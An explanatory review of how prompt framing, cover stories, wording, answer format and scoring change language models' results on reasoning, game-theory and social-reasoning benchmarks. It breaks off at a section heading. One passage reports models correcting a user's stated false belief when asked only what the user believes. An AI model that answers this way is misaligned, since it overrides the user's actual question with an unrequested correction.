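Psychologists can measure the effect of content more directly by keeping a problem's logical structure the same and changing its subject matter. The best-known example is the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The correct answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About one person in ten gets this right, and many choose A and 4.

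In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version of the Wason selection task about drinking in a bar. The four cards stood for people and read "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16", and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. About three-quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. This version has the same logical structure as the abstract one, so length of reasoning can't explain the difference in results.

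Even this comparison changes the task as well as the topic. Testing whether the rule about vowels is true may be harder than looking for people who break the law about beer. To separate these effects, researchers need further versions, such as one with an arbitrary rule that people are supposed to obey.

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports similar comparisons. It used new versions of Wason's task, some with rules that make everyday sense and others with arbitrary rules, and models generally did better with the sensible ones. In a separate test, models, like people, were more willing to accept an argument as valid when its conclusion was believable. Content can therefore change a model's accuracy even when the logic stays the same. But these tasks test logic, so they don't measure how large the effect would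 be for questions about what people believe or want.

A 2023 study by van Duijn and colleagues, which Babarczy and colleagues describe, comes closer to such a test for social reasoning. One new version of the Strange Stories test kept the structure but changed names, places and other surface details. Another tested the same kind of understanding in a new setting. Scores were largely stable across the changes for the seven models trained to follow instructions, and declined slightly for the four others. This suggests that a story's surface details may affect scores much less than the large gaps between benchmark categories imply, at least for the models and stories in that study.

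## Framing by speaker, cover story and wording of the dilemma

Changing the names and places in a problem may barely affect a model's score, but the model can answer very differently when someone else states the problem, the cover story changes or the prompt words the choice differently. Whether this is an error depends on the question. The number of marbles in a box doesn't depend on who asks, but a prediction about whether two people will share them should take their relationship into account, because friends share more readily than rivals.

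A framing effect is an error only if the frame changes nothing that the right answer depends on. The answer may depend not just on the facts but also on the player's goal, what other people are likely to do, or how much certainty the question requires.

When the task is to predict people's choices, a model that gives the same answer under every frame can be wrong, because people's choices may change with the frame. If a share h(f) of people choose an option under frame f and the model predicts m(f), its error is m(f) − h(f), regardless of how much its prediction changes between frames.

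In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed, while several models kept cooperating in both cases. A model that cooperated 56.1% of the time in both cases would be stable, but with changing partners its rate would be 27.6 percentage points above the human rate. Changing partners alters more than the wording, since a fixed partner can return a favour, but a cover story can convey similar information.

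### False beliefs held by the user or by someone else

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) studied whether models can tell facts, knowledge and beliefs apart. For the 2025 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they tested 24 models on KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions.

James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks it what percentage they believe humans use. The right answer is 10%, but ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth.

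The table shows how much worse models did at acknowledging false beliefs than true ones. The averages come from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the study. The newer models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and those released after it.

| Who holds the belief | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| The user ("I believe that...") | 34.3% | 38.6% |
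| Someone else ("Mary believes that...") | 1.6% | 15.5% |

Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user. But the newer models had little trouble with Mary's false beliefs, so they can attribute a false belief to someone. A habit of correcting the user would explain why they do worse with the user's false beliefs, because Mary is not there to be corrected. It would also explain why the gap for other people's beliefs almost closed in newer models while the gap for the user's beliefs barely changed.

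Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing a story in which a patient tells a doctor "I believe that..." and asking the model what the patient believes. If models did well on this but still failed when the user said the same words, the cause would be the user's role in the conversation rather than the word "I".

The answer is wrong under either explanation, because the question is about what the user believes, not whether the belief is true. A model could acknowledge the belief and then correct it, which would be more helpful than only correcting it. For instance, a doctor may need to acknowledge a patient's false belief to make a diagnosis. These failures matter in practice, but they are weak evidence that a model can't keep track of beliefs.

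### The same game between firms or friends

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four games, each with five cover stories. In every game, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without communicating. The table shows how many points a player earns.

| Game | Both choose C | Player C, other D | Player D, other C | Both choose D |
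|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The cover stories were a diplomatic summit, a business meeting, a negotiation over environmental policy, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion and a chat between friends. Each model played each combination 300 times, making 6,000 choices in total. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, later read the cooperation rates for business and friendship off the published charts:

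| Game | GPT-3.5, business → friends | GPT-4, business → friends | Llama 2, business → friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's delight | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

These figures measure choices, not accuracy, because the games have no correct answers. If a player cares only about their own points, D is always better in the prisoner's dilemma and C is always better in prisoner's delight. In the other two games, that player's best choice depends on what the other player does. But a player may also care about the other's points, and in the prisoner's dilemma two cooperators earn 10 points in total while two defectors earn 6.

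*GT-HarmBench* (2026) scores choices against two standards: the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing their own choice alone, and the best total outcome for both players. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken (another name for Snowdrift) raised 14 models' average score on the equilibrium standard by 7.7 points and lowered it on the total-outcome standard by 10.6 points.

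Lorè and Heydari's stories change the model's goal as well as the setting. In the business prompt, the goal is to make the largest profit for the model's firm, and the other chief executive wants the same. In the friendship prompt, the goal is to choose what is best for the friendship and the model's personal values, and the friend also wants to preserve the friendship. GPT-4 cited the friendship goal when Lorè and Heydari asked why it had cooperated. The other four stories set self-interested goals, and GPT-4 played them in broadly the same way, mostly defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift and cooperating in the other two games. Much of the jump in cooperation may therefore come from GPT-4 following its instructions. However, the friendship goal conflicted with the payoff prompt, which asked for the highest possible score in points in every story.

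A friend is probably more likely to cooperate than a rival, but this explains only some of the shifts. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns 10q + 2(1 − q) points on average and defecting earns 5q + 3(1 − q). Cooperating is therefore better when q is above 1/6, so expecting a friend to cooperate is a good reason to do the same. In Snowdrift, cooperating is better only when q is below 1/6, so a player who cares only about points should be less willing to cooperate with a friend. GPT-4 went from 0% to 99% cooperation in that game, so either its choices reflected something besides its own points or it associated friendship with cooperating.

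Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues measure how stable a model's choices are across two stories with the score

R = 1 − D / log 2

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A model that plays both stories identically scores 1, and one that always cooperates in one story and always defects in the other scores 0. From the rates above, GPT-4 scores about 0.05 in the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-3.5 scores about 0.95 in prisoner's delight. But GPT-3.5 defected most of the time in prisoner's delight, where defecting costs both players points. A model can be stable because it plays badly in every story, and Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues accordingly treat stability as separate from strategic skill.

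*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using two prompts with identical payoffs and the same instruction to maximise total points over ten rounds. The neutral prompt calls the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. However, only the neutral prompt names the prisoner's dilemma, which could cue the textbook answer.

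People also respond to a game's name. In a 2004 study by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, participants played the prisoner's dilemma differently depending on whether its name suggested Wall Street or a community. A model predicting how people will play should therefore take the name into account, but a model trying only to maximise its own points in a single round should ignore it, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

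### One vote described in two ways

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a change of wording on 82 models from eleven families. In the dilemma, everyone votes for A or B. A voters always survive, but B voters die if B gets less than half the votes.

One prompt describes the rules from the individual's point of view: you survive if you choose A, and you die if you choose B and fewer than half of people choose B. The other describes the outcome for the group: if more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives. Each model answered each prompt 20 times.

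Models chose B 4.3% of the time with the individual wording and 68.8% with the group wording. The fourteen Claude models never chose B with the individual wording or A with the group wording, though they gave neither answer in about a quarter of all runs. The three DeepSeek models changed least, choosing B 25% of the time with the individual wording and 35% with the group wording.

The survival rules are the same except in an exact tie, which the group wording does not cover. But only the individual wording includes an explicit statement that A is safe. With the group wording, a model has to infer this, and some may have failed to. Adding "everyone who chooses A survives" to the group prompt would test this.

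The wording could also affect how a voter expects others to vote. If everyone reads the group prompt and it makes B more attractive, B is more likely to win, and voting for it is less dangerous. A is still the safest choice for the individual, but someone who wants to protect B voters has a better reason to join them. The shift from 4.3% to 68.8% is therefore strong evidence that wording affects these models' choices, but it does not show that they reasoned badly. The shift also comes from a single pair of prompts, so we can't use the 3,280 responses to estimate the size of the effect for other dilemmas.

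A description of the other player can have a similar effect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated less when the prompt described their differences from the other player than when it described their similarities.

### Saying yes or no to a moral dilemma

A moral dilemma usually has no agreed answer, but a model can still contradict itself when the question is reworded. "Should she report her colleague?" and "Should she keep quiet about her colleague?" present the same choice, so a model that answers no to one should answer yes to the other.

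Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested this kind of consistency in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes prompts in which GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 gave advice or acted as a research participant. The first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and found that the models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did.

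If "no" always meant doing nothing, a preference for the word "no" could look like a preference for inaction. In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that models again favoured inaction, and that all except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" even when the physical action stayed the same. People did not show this second bias. Cheung and colleagues suggest, as 404 Media reports, that companies may introduce or amplify such biases when they train models to behave well.

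The bias towards "no" is an error even though the dilemmas have no answer key. Reversing the question changes neither the facts nor the available actions, so when a model answers "no" to both wordings, at least one answer must misrepresent what it would recommend.

Reversing the question shows that an answer is unstable but not why. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that "yes" is at once a word, a position on the page and an affirmative verdict, and a model may be drawn to any of these. To separate them, Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations, on 20 dilemmas. Each dilemma sets the greater good against a moral rule. Let p₊ be the probability that a model chooses the greater good when "yes" stands for that choice, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

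z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋

where z estimates the model's view and b its bias. A model that always favours the greater good has z = 1 and b = 0. A model that always answers "no" has z = 0 and b = −1, so its answers carry no information about its view.

Huang also varied which option came first and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. With thinking turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first. Of this, −0.21 came from the order and −0.70 was present whichever option came first. This estimate is based on fewer usable answers than planned. With neutral labels, Sonnet 4.5 had no clear preference for the affirmative verdict.

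OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had almost the opposite problem. Without reasoning, its bias was only −0.08 in the yes-or-no test, but +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict with neutral labels. The model may prefer to affirm but also avoid the word "yes", which would hide the preference in the yes-or-no test. A test that only reversed the question would therefore rank Luna among the most consistent models.

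More reasoning helped both models. Sonnet 4.5's bias moved 0.70 towards zero, and Luna's preference for affirming fell to +0.22, though Luna's score on the yes-or-no test hardly changed.

The wording mattered most when a model rated the two actions about equally. When it clearly favoured one, it usually gave the same verdict on both versions of the question. A benchmark of clear-cut dilemmas could therefore make a model look consistent even if wording easily sways it on closer ones.

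One weakness is that Huang's two questions, whether the model approves of a course of action and whether it opposes it, are not perfect opposites. A person with no firm view could answer no to both without contradiction, so some of Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no" may reflect neutrality. Neutrality would not explain the effect of printed order, or the effect Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* when they only relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

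Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words, and had two other models classify the answers. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored and never assigned opposite decisions. These decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' separate numerical ratings of the two courses of action. Most of these models therefore seem to have fairly stable views that a yes-or-no question can obscure.

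### Asking what happened or what is likelier

Some rewordings change how much certainty a question requires. In tests by Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony and hints but failed the faux pas test. In one story with two characters, Lisa and Jill, it could tell that Lisa probably didn't know Jill's curtains were new, but it usually would not commit to that answer.

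Asking whether Lisa knew is different from asking whether it is more likely that she knew or that she didn't, because a reader can be unsure and still think it more likely that she didn't. GPT-4's different answers to the two questions are therefore compatible, and the difference alone is not a framing error. A low score on the first question fairly measures how often GPT-4 gives the expected answer, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 cannot work out what Lisa probably knew.

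### Comparisons with a fixed answer

Arithmetic problems have a fixed correct answer, so researchers can count framing errors directly. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) introduces MathComp, a benchmark of 300 problems that compare two people's spending, time or other quantities. The model has to classify the second person's total as more than, less than or equal to the first person's.

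Six models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families answered each problem under 14 versions of the prompt. Some versions were neutral, while others contained a direct question, such as whether Person A spent more, or a hint, such as "Person A often spends more". The hints should make no difference, because the problem gives all the numbers and the model doesn't have to guess.

Shafiei and colleagues measure how often a model wrongly gives a particular answer, as a share of the problems for which that answer is wrong:

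error towards "more" = wrong answers of "more" / problems whose answer is not "more"

With the neutral wording at the start of the prompt, this error ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for the smallest Qwen model. Models rarely answered "equal" wrongly with neutral wording, but mentioning equality raised the rate of that error to as much as 94%. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models tend towards whichever comparative word the prompt contains.

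Sonnet's results fit this conclusion less well. The table shows that the model made errors towards "more" when the problems did not mention anyone's race or gender.

| Wording | At the start of the prompt | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 26.3% | 45.5% |
| Question with "more" | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Question with "less" | 23.9% | 31.5% |
| Question with "equal" | 5.2% | 16.9% |
| Hint with "more" | 28.2% | 24.9% |
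| Hint with "less" | 51.2% | 58.2% |
| Hint with "equal" | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Sonnet wrongly answered "more" most often when the hint contained the word "less". This makes sense if it was following the hint's meaning and not just repeating a word. The question is about Person B, who probably spends more if Person A often spends less. Relying on the hint is still an error, but a different one from copying the word "less".

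When the prompt began with a question containing "more", describing the second person by race or gender raised Sonnet's rate of errors towards "more" from 20.2% to between 29% and 46%, depending on the description. The rate rose for every group tested, including white people and men, so comparing these results only with the original wording can't show bias against a particular group.

Letting models reason freely before answering brought most of the error rates below 30%. Requiring the reasoning and answer in a fixed format worked less well, partly because models sometimes solved the problem but stated the result for the wrong person. A model might correctly work out that Person B spends more, then report that "Person A spends less". The scorer would record "less" and mark the answer wrong.

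## Prompt wording, answer format and scoring

On MathComp, some models solved the problem but reported the result for the wrong person. A scorer can also miss a correct, clearly stated answer, for example when a model writes "fifty years" and the key has "50 years". The instructions, the layout of the options and the scoring method are not part of the story, but they can change a score as much as editing the story does.

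In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that changes to formatting alone, such as capitalization, spacing and separators, could change a model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 points. In 2024 Moran Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing a task's instructions could change how models rank. Researchers still disagree about how much of this variation comes from the models and how much from the way their answers are scored.

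### Choosing a letter or scoring the answer text

Social IQa gives three possible answers to each question, so guessing is right about 33% of the time. A researcher can list the answers with letters in the prompt and check which letter the model assigns the highest probability, or leave out the list, add each answer to the question in turn, and check which text gets the highest probability.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tried both methods on 15 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each model answered 1,000 Social IQa questions, with five worked examples in the prompt. The table shows six of the models.

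| Model | Chooses a letter | Scored on answer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 33.5% | 46.4% |
| Falcon 7B | 33.9% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.2% | 62.6% |
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 version | 76.1% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.9% | 65.6% |

Falcon scores 5 points higher than OLMo on answer texts but 42 points lower on letters. Although its 33.9% on letters is no better than guessing, its score on answer texts shows some knowledge of social situations. It lacks the skill of answering with a letter, which models learn during training. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, OLMo's letter answers stayed near chance for about the first 400 billion tokens (word pieces) of training, while its score on answer texts was already higher.

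Scoring answer texts, by contrast, lowers strong models' scores because the prompt never includes the options side by side, so a model can't compare them.

This method also needs a correction for length, because every added word lowers a text's probability. If each word had a probability of 0.5, a two-word answer would get 0.25 and a four-word answer 0.06. One correction divides the log-probability of answer a to question q by the answer's length:

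score = ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a

Another compares the answer's probability with and without the question:

score = ln [P(a | q) / P(a | "Answer:")]

The table uses the correction by characters, which puts Falcon 5 points ahead of OLMo. OLMo would lead by 1.3 points with the other correction and by 0.6 with no correction. Leads that small could be chance on 1,000 questions, but Falcon's lead clearly depends on a technical choice unrelated to social reasoning.

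Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and reporting the higher score. This gives weak models credit for knowledge that one format alone could miss, but Falcon's published 60.1% and OLMo's 76.1% were therefore measured in different formats. Many publications don't state the format. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, on one public leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's own documentation. Both used 25 worked examples, but the leaderboard scored answer texts and Meta used letters. A difference in set-up could also be why two studies of SimpleToM reported such different averages for GPT-3.5.

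Small changes to the prompt mattered much less. Gu and colleagues tested five base models on three other benchmarks. They changed "A." to "A)" and "Answer" to "Correct answer", added a blank line, and replaced three of the five worked examples. No score moved by more than 2.8 points.

### Option order

If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model can't get a high score just by preferring one letter. A model that always chooses B, for example, will score close to chance. But such a preference can still make a model miss questions it could otherwise answer.

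For their comparison with OmniToM, Bawatneh and colleagues followed ToMBench in taking a majority vote over five random orders of the answer options. Voting reduces the effect of position, but it also raises scores. If a model answers a two-option question correctly 80% of the time, independently for each order, the majority of its five answers will be right 94% of the time. A score based on voting is therefore not comparable with one based on a single order, and it hides how often the model changed its answer.

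### Rigid scoring as an explanation

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

The six benchmarks were three multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), NarrativeQA (questions about novels and film scripts), MATH, and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered under twelve prompts, which differed in their instructions, option labels and way of asking for the answer.

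Hua and colleagues first scored the answers by fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the options. For NarrativeQA, they counted the words each answer shared with the reference answer, so "fifty years" got half marks against "50 years". They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each written answer matched the reference.

They measured sensitivity in two ways. One is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the twelve prompts. The other is how well the models' ranking under one prompt agrees with their ranking under another, averaged over all pairs of prompts. For K models, the agreement between two rankings is

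ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

Gemma 2's scores varied much less across prompts when the judge replaced the fixed scoring rule. Under the fixed rule, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The next table shows the average rank correlations.

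| Benchmark | Fixed rule | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

For the three multiple-choice tests, only the four open models have scores under the fixed rule, so the fair comparison is between the first two columns. Between those columns, rankings became much more stable but still varied considerably on GPQA. The last column is higher partly because the commercial models are stronger than the open ones. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models averaged 94% to 96% and the open models 83% to 90%, so most of the ranking stays the same whatever the prompt.

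A fixed scoring rule can work well, as it did on MATH, where the scorer accepts equivalent expressions and rankings were as stable as with the judge. The problems elsewhere came from rules too narrow to cover the answers models gave.

For multiple choice, changing the scorer also changed the task, because under the fixed rule the models never wrote an answer. The rule used the probabilities of the bare options as the next word. One of the prompts asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so the most probable next word is probably "I", and the probabilities of the options at that point may mean little. The experiment therefore shows that this scoring method is unreliable across prompts, but it does not separate the effect of the scorer from the effect of having the models write an answer.

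### Sensitivity as a share of variance

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made changes that should not affect the right answer. They found that these changes accounted for about half of the variance in most open models' results, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

One study tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge, none of which tested social reasoning. Some changes to the prompts damaged the question's text with typos, missing short words or stray spaces. Others added quotation marks, blank lines, a persona or an emotional appeal, or paraphrased the question. Each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo. But when GPT-5 checked 2,400 of the riskiest edits, it found only five that removed or changed something needed for the answer.

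The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

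None of these drops is anywhere near half of a model's score except, perhaps, the effect of padding on Llama 3.1 8B, which took its accuracy from 43% to 22%. The "half" refers to variance, which Romanou and colleagues calculate from a grid of right and wrong answers with a row for each question and a column for each version of the prompt:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

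Variance between questions is high when a model always gets some questions right and others wrong, while variance within a question is high when the model answers it correctly under some prompts but not others. Their measure of brittleness is the share of total variance that is within questions.

A prompt can change which questions a model gets right without changing its score. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right under every prompt, 20 wrong under every prompt, and the other 20 right under half of the prompts. Its average accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 20 unstable questions contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the prompt accounts for about 24% of the variance. The model could still score 70% under every prompt if it always gets 10 of those 20 questions right, even though which 10 varies.

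If the 20 questions the model always got wrong became easy, the total variance would fall to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the prompt's share would rise to 56%, although the number of unstable questions would be the same. Romanou and colleagues make a similar point about MMLU and GPQA, where prompts account for more than half of the variance. They suggest that many models now have similar ability on these tests. A test that is too hard can also raise the prompt's share, because a model that guesses on every question will be right under some prompts and wrong under others.

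Their estimates of the prompt's effect are also upper limits. Each model answered each version only once, so the estimates include any randomness in its output.

### How far the two studies disagree

The studies overlap most on paraphrasing. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions and Romanou and colleagues reworded the questions, and both found little effect on accuracy for most models. GPT-5 is the exception, with a drop of up to 5.7 points. Its accuracy also fell by 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, compared with 0.2 points for Claude, so GPT-5's losses may not be specific to paraphrasing.

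None of the twelve prompts in *Flaw or Artifact?* contained typos or padding, which lowered scores the most in *Brittlebench*. Rigid scoring may also have caused some of that drop. Romanou and colleagues let models reason freely but read the answer only from a marked field. When the prompt contained worked examples and quotation marks around the text, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 33% to 11%, well below guessing. The model probably often failed to put an answer in the field. Having people or a judge read those responses would show how many contained a right answer.

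Whether such a failure should count depends on the use. In *Brittlebench*'s programming test, models copied the stray spaces from the prompt into their code, producing, for example, "return numbe r". The logic was right, but the program would not run, so it seems fair to mark it wrong.

The studies differ most in what they count as sensitivity. Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve prompts. Human marking removes most of the problem of rigid scoring rules, but a model was still right under some prompts and wrong under others on 27% of the questions, ranging from 12% for SimpleQA to 48% for GPQA. Hua and colleagues describe this as minimal variation because agreement between prompts was well above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 to 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement).

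These kappas convert into the measure used in *Brittlebench*. For n prompts,

prompt's share of variance = (1 − κ)(n − 1) / n

With twelve prompts, the result is between 19% and 30%, depending on the benchmark. This is close to the "more than a quarter" that Romanou and colleagues report for commercial models and present as a serious weakness. The match is rough, because the samples are small and come from one model per benchmark, but it suggests that both studies may be describing similar behaviour, in which many of a model's individual answers change while its overall score barely moves.

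Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the order of their six open models in 63% of cases, but a swap between two adjacent models is enough to count. The average rank correlation was above 0.8 for most changes when the prompt had no worked examples, but fell to between 0.63 and 0.67 for padding with quotation marks and blank lines. The two studies' correlations can't be compared directly, because one swap between adjacent models gives a correlation of 0.94 with six models and 0.80 with four.

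A sensible scorer therefore removes much of the problem that Sclar and Mizrahi raised for measuring a model's average accuracy, at least for clean prompts. The problem remains for testing whether a model can answer a particular question. This matters for minimal pairs, because the model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to the edit.

### Changing the scorer on a social benchmark

Answer format and scoring affect models' results on OmniToM, a social-reasoning benchmark. In its labelling task, 14.4% of Qwen3 8B's output was unusable, compared with 3.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and almost none for most larger models. Qwen scored 64.3% and Llama 62.7%, a gap of 1.6 points. If all unusable output counted as wrong, Qwen was right on about 75% of its usable labels and Llama on about 65%, which would widen the gap to about 10 points.

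Scores for listing a story's beliefs depend even more on the scorer, because a judge has to decide whether two differently worded statements mean the same thing. Bawatneh and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge, GPT-5, with Llama 3.3 70B. Separately, they replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5's reference lists with lists by Mistral Large. They kept the models' answers the same in both tests, but left out Llama models when Llama was the judge and Mistral models when Mistral Large wrote the references.

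| Model | Original F₁ | Llama as judge | Mistral's references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6 | – | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.0 | 74.8 | 63.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56.5 | 70.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8 | – | 58.0 |
| Mistral Large | 53.5 | 72.3 | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.6 | 70.4 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | – | 52.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7 | 57.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2 | – | 40.8 |

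The Llama judge raised scores by 14.30 to 18.78 points, and Mistral's references raised them by 1.56 to 7.12. The models ranked in broadly the same order after each change. The two Mistral models swapped places under the Llama judge. With Mistral's references, Gemma overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B overtook Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some of these models' original scores were not especially close. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Gemma by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 4.6. That interval covers only the choice of stories, so it did not account for the change in references that made the lead disappear.

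In *Flaw or Artifact?*, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of ARC-Challenge answers changed no model's average accuracy by more than a point. The judge only had to recognise which of four options a model had chosen. Language models are good at this, so using one as a judge is a reasonable way to avoid rigid scoring on multiple-choice tests. Deciding whether "Xiao Li might vacate the office if persuaded" matches "Xiao Li may swap offices if Xiao Hong persuades him" requires much more interpretation.

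GPT-5 is a better judge than Llama for OmniToM. On a set of trial answers, it matched human judgments of individual statements 87.8% of the time, compared with 75.9% for Llama. Both models scored the answers too high, with an average F₁ of 64.5 from GPT-5 and 75.3 from Llama, compared with about 58 from human scoring. If GPT-5 inflated scores on the full benchmark by the same amount, the published scores for listing beliefs are about 6 points too high.

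## How much uncertainty a single score carries

A scorer that is too generous, like the judges of OmniToM's belief lists, pushes every score in the same direction. Chance can push a score either way. If the researchers had written different stories of the same kind, the model would have got a slightly different share of them right. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For a model that answers a share p of n independent questions correctly,

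SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval, which should contain the model's true accuracy in 95 of 100 such tests. GPT-4o's judgement score on SimpleToM is 15.3% ± 2.1, and the 2.1 matches this formula with n = 1,147.

### Scores based on a few questions

The margins are much wider for edited false-belief stories. The 95% intervals in the supplement to the study by Nickel and colleagues imply that each percentage is based on only 6 to 14 false-belief questions, depending on the model and the class of edit. The counts differ between models partly because the researchers dropped answers in an unusable format. Yi's 42.9% on unedited stories, for example, is 6 right out of 14. Its standard error is √(0.429 × 0.571/14), or 13.2 points, so the 95% margin is about 26 points and Yi's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

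With so few questions, the formula becomes unreliable. Llama 3 answered all 14 unedited questions correctly, which makes p(1 − p) zero and implies no uncertainty. Mixtral got 1 of 14 right with transparent containers, and its interval would start at −6%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with a known true accuracy and found that, even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson and Bayesian intervals, which stay accurate on small tests.

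Nickel and colleagues' intervals avoid the worst of these problems. They match a correction that adds two right and two wrong answers before applying the formula, which gives 21% to 67% for Yi and 74% to 100% for Llama 3. Even with intervals this wide, Mixtral's fall from 92.9% on unedited stories (66% to 100%) to 7.1% with transparent containers (0% to 34%) is far too large to be chance. Vicuna's rise from 27.3% (10% to 57%) to 69.2% (42% to 87%) is much less certain.

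### Several questions about one story

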